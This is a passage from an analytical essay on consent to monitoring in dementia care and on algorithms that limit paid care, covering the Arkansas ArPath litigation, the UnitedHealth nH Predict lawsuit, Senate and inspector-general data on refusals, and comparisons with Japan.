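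Some residents and relatives want a camera they can rely on when needed. *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* notes that a camera can reassure people who are afraid of falling, though not everyone wants one in their room. In workshops described in *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* (2017), people involved in dementia care supported putting cameras in the homes of people with dementia, who typically lived alone, and giving their families access, but with significant conditions about privacy. The project was small and collected the views of the people who would be monitoring the cameras.

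People with dementia can explain what they object to. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (2025) reports what they and their relatives said about several technologies, including cameras that recognise emotions. A man called Mr. Schwarz compared the cameras to constant observation and said, "I'd rather go somewhere else or something." Others wanted to be free to show negative emotions, not just the ones other people would like to see. One relative worried that the person with dementia might not notice the filming.

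Mr. Schwarz's answer is to go somewhere else, but a nursing-home resident may not be able to. Berridge and Grigorovich (2022), in *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, explain that a sizeable minority of nursing-home residents could live somewhere less restrictive. But Medicaid, the public insurance that covers about two-thirds of residents in the United States, requires states to provide nursing-home care and doesn't require them to provide care at home. A resident who dislikes the monitoring may have to put up with it because she can't afford to leave.

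Someone who still lives at home is in a stronger position. *Adopting assistive technologies for the support and care of people* (2026), a study of people with mild dementia living at home, describes how they decide whether to use a device. They weigh what they can already manage without it against its likely benefits and harms, and consider how much they trust it. Above all, they want to keep control of their lives and avoid stress. A diagnosis of dementia is therefore no reason to avoid asking someone whether she wants a device, especially early on, when she could also say what she would want later.

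Consenting to monitoring once is not enough if a person can't later change her mind. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) warns that monitoring can turn from protection into intrusive surveillance when a person can't fully consent or meaningfully withdraw, and it calls for safeguards that adapt as her capacity changes. Japan's productivity add-ons allow a family member to consent for a resident, so a care home could rely on a daughter's agreement and ignore the mother when she later pulls at the sensor.

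*Delirium superimposed on dementia in nursing homes* (2026), a German research team's study plan, requires written consent from each resident's legal representative, but researchers must also stop an assessment if the resident shows, in words or otherwise, that she doesn't want it. The representative can refuse the activity sensor, a patch worn on the skin, without withdrawing her from the rest of the study. If the sensor distresses her, the team will remove it at once.

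Even under these rules, a resident who stops an assessment may not stop the collection of data about her, because the researchers will try to get the missing information from nursing staff. The rule on distress also works best for a device she can feel, such as a patch that may itch. It works less well for a sensor under the mattress or on the ceiling, which she can't feel or pull at.

Staff may also object to monitoring. *Moving beyond ‘safety’ versus ‘autonomy’* (Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues, 2019) points out that the debate has focused far more on the monitoring of residents than of workers. A system that logs when a resident called can also log how long a worker took to arrive. But the worker can at least complain through a union or find another job.

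A home that wanted to know whether its monitors suited residents could borrow the German team's approach by asking each resident about the monitor at the start, asking again when her condition changed, and trying a few nights with the sensor off if she seemed uneasy. It could also record how many residents or relatives asked to have a monitor removed, and how often it agreed. If the home has monitors in all 60 rooms and has never removed one, either all 60 residents are content or nobody has given them a real chance to refuse.

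## What American court records show about software that limits paid care

When an insurer or public agency cuts someone's care, she can sometimes sue, and a judge can order the deployer to hand over its training materials and records of its targets and staff incentives. Researchers rarely get such documents through surveys or fieldwork. In the two main American cases, the deployer also pays for the care, so it saves money when people get less of it. But much of a court file is one side's argument, so it matters who made each claim and whether a judge has ruled on it.

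### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

Medicaid also pays for people with low incomes to get help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received, according to the Associated Press (2018).

The Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an assessment called ArPath in 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. In January 2016 it merged its programmes for disabled adults and older people into one, ARChoices, and began using ArPath to set hours of care as well. Software sorted people by their answers into "resource utilization groups", which determined their hours. A small error in the assessment, which had previously mattered mainly to people near the eligibility cutoff, could now reduce the care of anyone in the programme.

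The journalist Colin Lecher described several such errors in The Verge in 2018. A score of three instead of four on a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because of the amputation. The software company had also used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, so hundreds of people were given the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

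In 2016 the department reduced the approved care of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, among others, according to an *Order* that year by the federal judge D.P. Marshall. In January 2017 seven people sued in a state court. They alleged that the switch from nurses to an algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would leave someone who had been getting eight hours of help a day with about four and a half. The figure describes people who had reason to sue, so the average change across the programme may have been much smaller.

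The state argued that the algorithm made decisions consistent. If nurses use their own judgement, two people with the same needs can get different hours because one nurse is more generous or one client argues better. The federal Medicaid regulator had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that, during the litigation, a federal official told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". The department therefore could not return to the old system.

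But a consistent formula can repeat the same error, as happened with the coding of cerebral palsy. Consistency also doesn't require lower hours, because sorting people into groups is a separate decision from choosing how many hours each group gets. A state that wanted only consistency could have kept total hours the same. Comparing the programme's total hours before and after 2016, adjusted for the number of people and their needs, would be a better test of the state's purpose than the hours of seven plaintiffs.

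### What the Arkansas courts decided

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. It agreed that the plaintiffs were likely to win and that the cuts could do them irreparable harm.

The plaintiffs won on a narrow point. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department hadn't given the public proper notice before it began using the algorithm, and he barred its use until the department had properly adopted a rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that he had to order the department to stop again a week later, and puts the number of people in the programme at about 8,800. He then held the department in contempt of court, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

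These rulings did not decide how many hours anyone needed, so the department could bring the algorithm back by following the correct procedure. When it sought legislators' approval for its rules, disabled people testified that the algorithm had left them with too little help, and two public health committees recommended against approval. A legislative subcommittee let the rules through anyway. One of its chairmen, Kim Hammer, told the people who had testified that this was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department said it was considering more flexibility in the system it hoped to introduce the following year.

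A later change to the appeal rules may have protected people better than the notice requirement. The Arkansas Department of Human Services proposed that benefits continue automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out. Someone who needs help getting out of bed can't go without that help for months while waiting for a decision.

### What nH Predict does, according to its owner

Older Americans can get their public health insurance, Medicare, through a private company. Under these Medicare Advantage plans, the government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. One of the larger costs is rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare has used a contractor, naviHealth, to manage such care since July 2019. UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

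naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients. It estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will need, how far she will recover and where she will go next. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls it a support tool that helps staff plan, for example by arranging home care or safety devices before the patient leaves.

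The memorandum relies on sworn declarations by Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler, who state that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors. According to the declarations, only these doctors refuse coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Sworn testimony carries more weight than a press statement, but the patients' lawyers have not yet tested it at trial.

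Even if the company's reply is entirely true, the software could still affect how long people stay. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although they have the final say on the dates. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending cover, a patient with three reviews would have a 14% chance of losing care she needs (1 − 0.95³). A short prediction that led to early and frequent reviews would therefore increase wrongful refusals, even if the doctors never saw the prediction. This is only a possible route.

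### A target of 1%

The evidence that staff had to follow the prediction comes mainly from journalism. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, found that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. Employees who deviated from the predictions risked dismissal, according to the reporters' summary for the Online Journalism Awards. UnitedHealth and naviHealth had repeatedly told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide.

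For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. An overall target leaves more room than that for individual patients, because a long stay can offset a short one. But a coordinator whose patients all seem to need extra time has no short stays to offset the long ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that if her job depends on the target, she will focus on the gap between the actual and predicted stay, which her manager can easily measure, and give less attention to whether a patient can manage the stairs at home, which her manager can't easily measure.

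In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers, Simeon Morbey and colleagues, allege that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from nH Predict's predictions, and that the predictions therefore dictate coverage. They list how long each patient's cover lasted, for example about 19 days for Gene Lokken and about eight for Darlene Buckner. Frank Perry entered a facility four times, and his cover ended after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. UnitedHealth denies the allegations about nH Predict.

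Many people recover enough to leave within three weeks, so a short stay doesn't prove that the software ended it. Comparing each patient's last day of cover with the day nH Predict projected would be more informative. If cover ended on or just before that day far more often than chance would explain, it would be hard to argue that the prediction only helped staff plan.

STAT (2023) reported that UnitedHealth's reviewers had to apply a set of restrictions to rehabilitation. In early November 2023, managers abruptly told the reviewers to stop following the restrictions and use more discretion, according to an employee and internal documents. Federal regulators were about to begin auditing insurers' refusals. The company could make this change without altering any software.

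### What the Senate found in the insurers' files

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority party's staff on the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines how often the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused requests for prior authorization, meaning approval before care begins. The inquiry had access to more than 280,000 pages from the insurers.

| UnitedHealthcare requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
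|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care in a facility after hospital | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Nursing facilities only | 1.4% | – | – | 12.6% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | – | – | 7.6% |

The rise was specific to care after hospital, so a general tightening of the rules can't explain it. The sharpest increase came around the time UnitedHealthcare moved more of this work to naviHealth in 2021. But these figures cover refused admissions, whereas the main complaint about nH Predict is that it cut stays short. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not make admission decisions.

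The subcommittee also describes a patient for whom nH Predict projected 16.6 days of care. According to her lawyer, her coverage ended on day 17. This fits the pattern alleged in the lawsuit, but it is one case, and she entered the facility in June 2019, a month before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare.

Minutes from 2021 describe a different UnitedHealthcare model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a human reviewer. In tests, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That explanation may be right, since a good tool can find reasons to refuse as well as to approve. A committee tentatively approved the model and planned to consider later whether to send more cases to human reviewers.

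The clearest evidence of purpose comes from another insurer, CVS, which tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should refuse. In 2022 CVS shelved a plan to make care easier to get by requiring fewer prior authorizations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Some of the refused care may have been unnecessary, but CVS was judging its software and its rules partly by how much money they saved.

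### Refusals that rarely survive an appeal

A 2026 report by the federal health department's inspector general, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that 19 insurers refused 12% of the requests for nursing-facility care made to them in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors.

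Patients and their providers appealed only 18% of refusals, but insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. For naviHealth's refusals, the reversal rate was 97%. If naviHealth refused 140 of 1,000 requests and patients appealed at the average rate, about 25 would appeal and 24 would win. The other 115 would go without the care, pay for it themselves or find an alternative. Their cases would probably be weaker on average, so the 97% rate may not apply to them. But if even a quarter had good cases, about 29 people who did not appeal would have been wrongly refused, more than the 24 who won on appeal.

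Posts that spread on social media in September 2026 had the same problem. They claimed that UnitedHealth used an AI with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the posts to the existing lawsuit. The lawsuit's figure is based on refusals that people appealed, so it doesn't measure how often the software's predictions are wrong.

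UnitedHealth said in declarations that coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the requests in the inspector general's figures. If that is true, naviHealth was still refusing many people who should have been admitted after it stopped using the software for these decisions. Removing a disputed tool may change little if the deployer keeps the same financial interest and staff.

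For-profit insurers refused 13% of requests and non-profit insurers refused 8%, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. This fits Hart and colleagues' prediction that owners who can keep the savings will cut more, although the two kinds of insurer may have different members. The largest difference was between patients, with insurers and their contractors refusing 40% of requests from people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% from everyone else. Some reviewers may have assumed that these residents already had enough care, but a home that provides daily help doesn't necessarily provide skilled nursing or therapy.

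### Where the UnitedHealth lawsuit stands

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families pursue claims that the company broke its contract and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make decisions about care, and the families argue that an algorithm made them. The outcome could therefore depend on who or what made the decisions rather than on whether patients needed more rehabilitation.

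The most useful ruling so far for understanding the company's purpose is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to disclose:

- what it wanted nH Predict to achieve, and whether it designed the software to replace doctors' decisions
- the savings it expected on care after hospital, including from buying naviHealth
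- how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about this care
- how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the software

She set the starting date at 2017, two years before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so that the families' lawyers can see what changed. She refused their request for the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the software. This may do little to stop them from establishing the company's priorities, because a target for staff would appear in a performance review or an email, not in the code.

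Elkins postponed deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage. Her order cites the Senate's figures only to explain why certain documents are relevant. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations but admits that Lokken had a fractured leg and ankle, that he appealed, and that the company didn't cover his care after the refusal. It also argues that the case shouldn't proceed as a class action because each patient's circumstances differ. At that point, the court had not certified a class and had given the families until 14 October to disclose their experts. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on the main dispute.

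### Who saves, and who can appeal

Arkansas made three changes at once. It used an existing assessment for a new purpose, assigned a number of hours to each group, and stopped letting nurses depart from the result. At UnitedHealth, the reporting and the allegations are mainly about how free staff were to depart from the software's result. In the earlier example of the bed alarms, the deployer's priorities were visible in a setting. A target for staff can have the same effect as such a setting without any change to the software.

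Japanese nursing homes save by using less staff time, not by refusing to pay for someone else's care.

| | Arkansas home care | Medicare Advantage | Japanese nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saves if people get less care | The state and the federal government | The insurer | The home |
| Legal minimum | An approved assessment method; the rulings set no minimum hours | The same basic cover as ordinary Medicare | A set number of staff for all residents together |
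| How someone can object | Appeal against the hours | Appeal against the refusal | Complain to the home or the municipality |
| What happens meanwhile | Care continues, under the later proposal | The patient may have to pay or leave | The home's routine usually continues |

The Japanese staffing standard protects residents as a group but doesn't entitle any of them to a particular amount of attention. An American patient formally has a stronger individual right. Since 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may refuse care in a nursing facility only if the patient doesn't meet ordinary Medicare's criteria for it. But the patient has to enforce that right while ill. When her coverage ends, she gets a notice, but she gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals. Patients often don't know that an algorithm was involved, and those who pay for their own care can spend months trying to recover the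 cost, as Ross and Herman found.

Japan does have a closer equivalent to the Arkansas system. Its long-term care insurance uses a computer to estimate a person's care needs from an interview, and the resulting care level limits how much care the insurance covers. But a panel of health and welfare professionals reviews the estimate alongside a doctor's opinion and can change the level before the municipality decides. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to a prefectural board. A formula therefore doesn't have to exclude professional judgement, as the federal regulator insisted in Arkansas.

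These Japanese safeguards apply to the amount of care the insurance covers. A nursing home resident has no comparable appeal if the manager makes the alarms less sensitive or ends the two o'clock round. She may never learn that someone decided to reduce her night visits, whereas an American patient receives a notice when her coverage stops.
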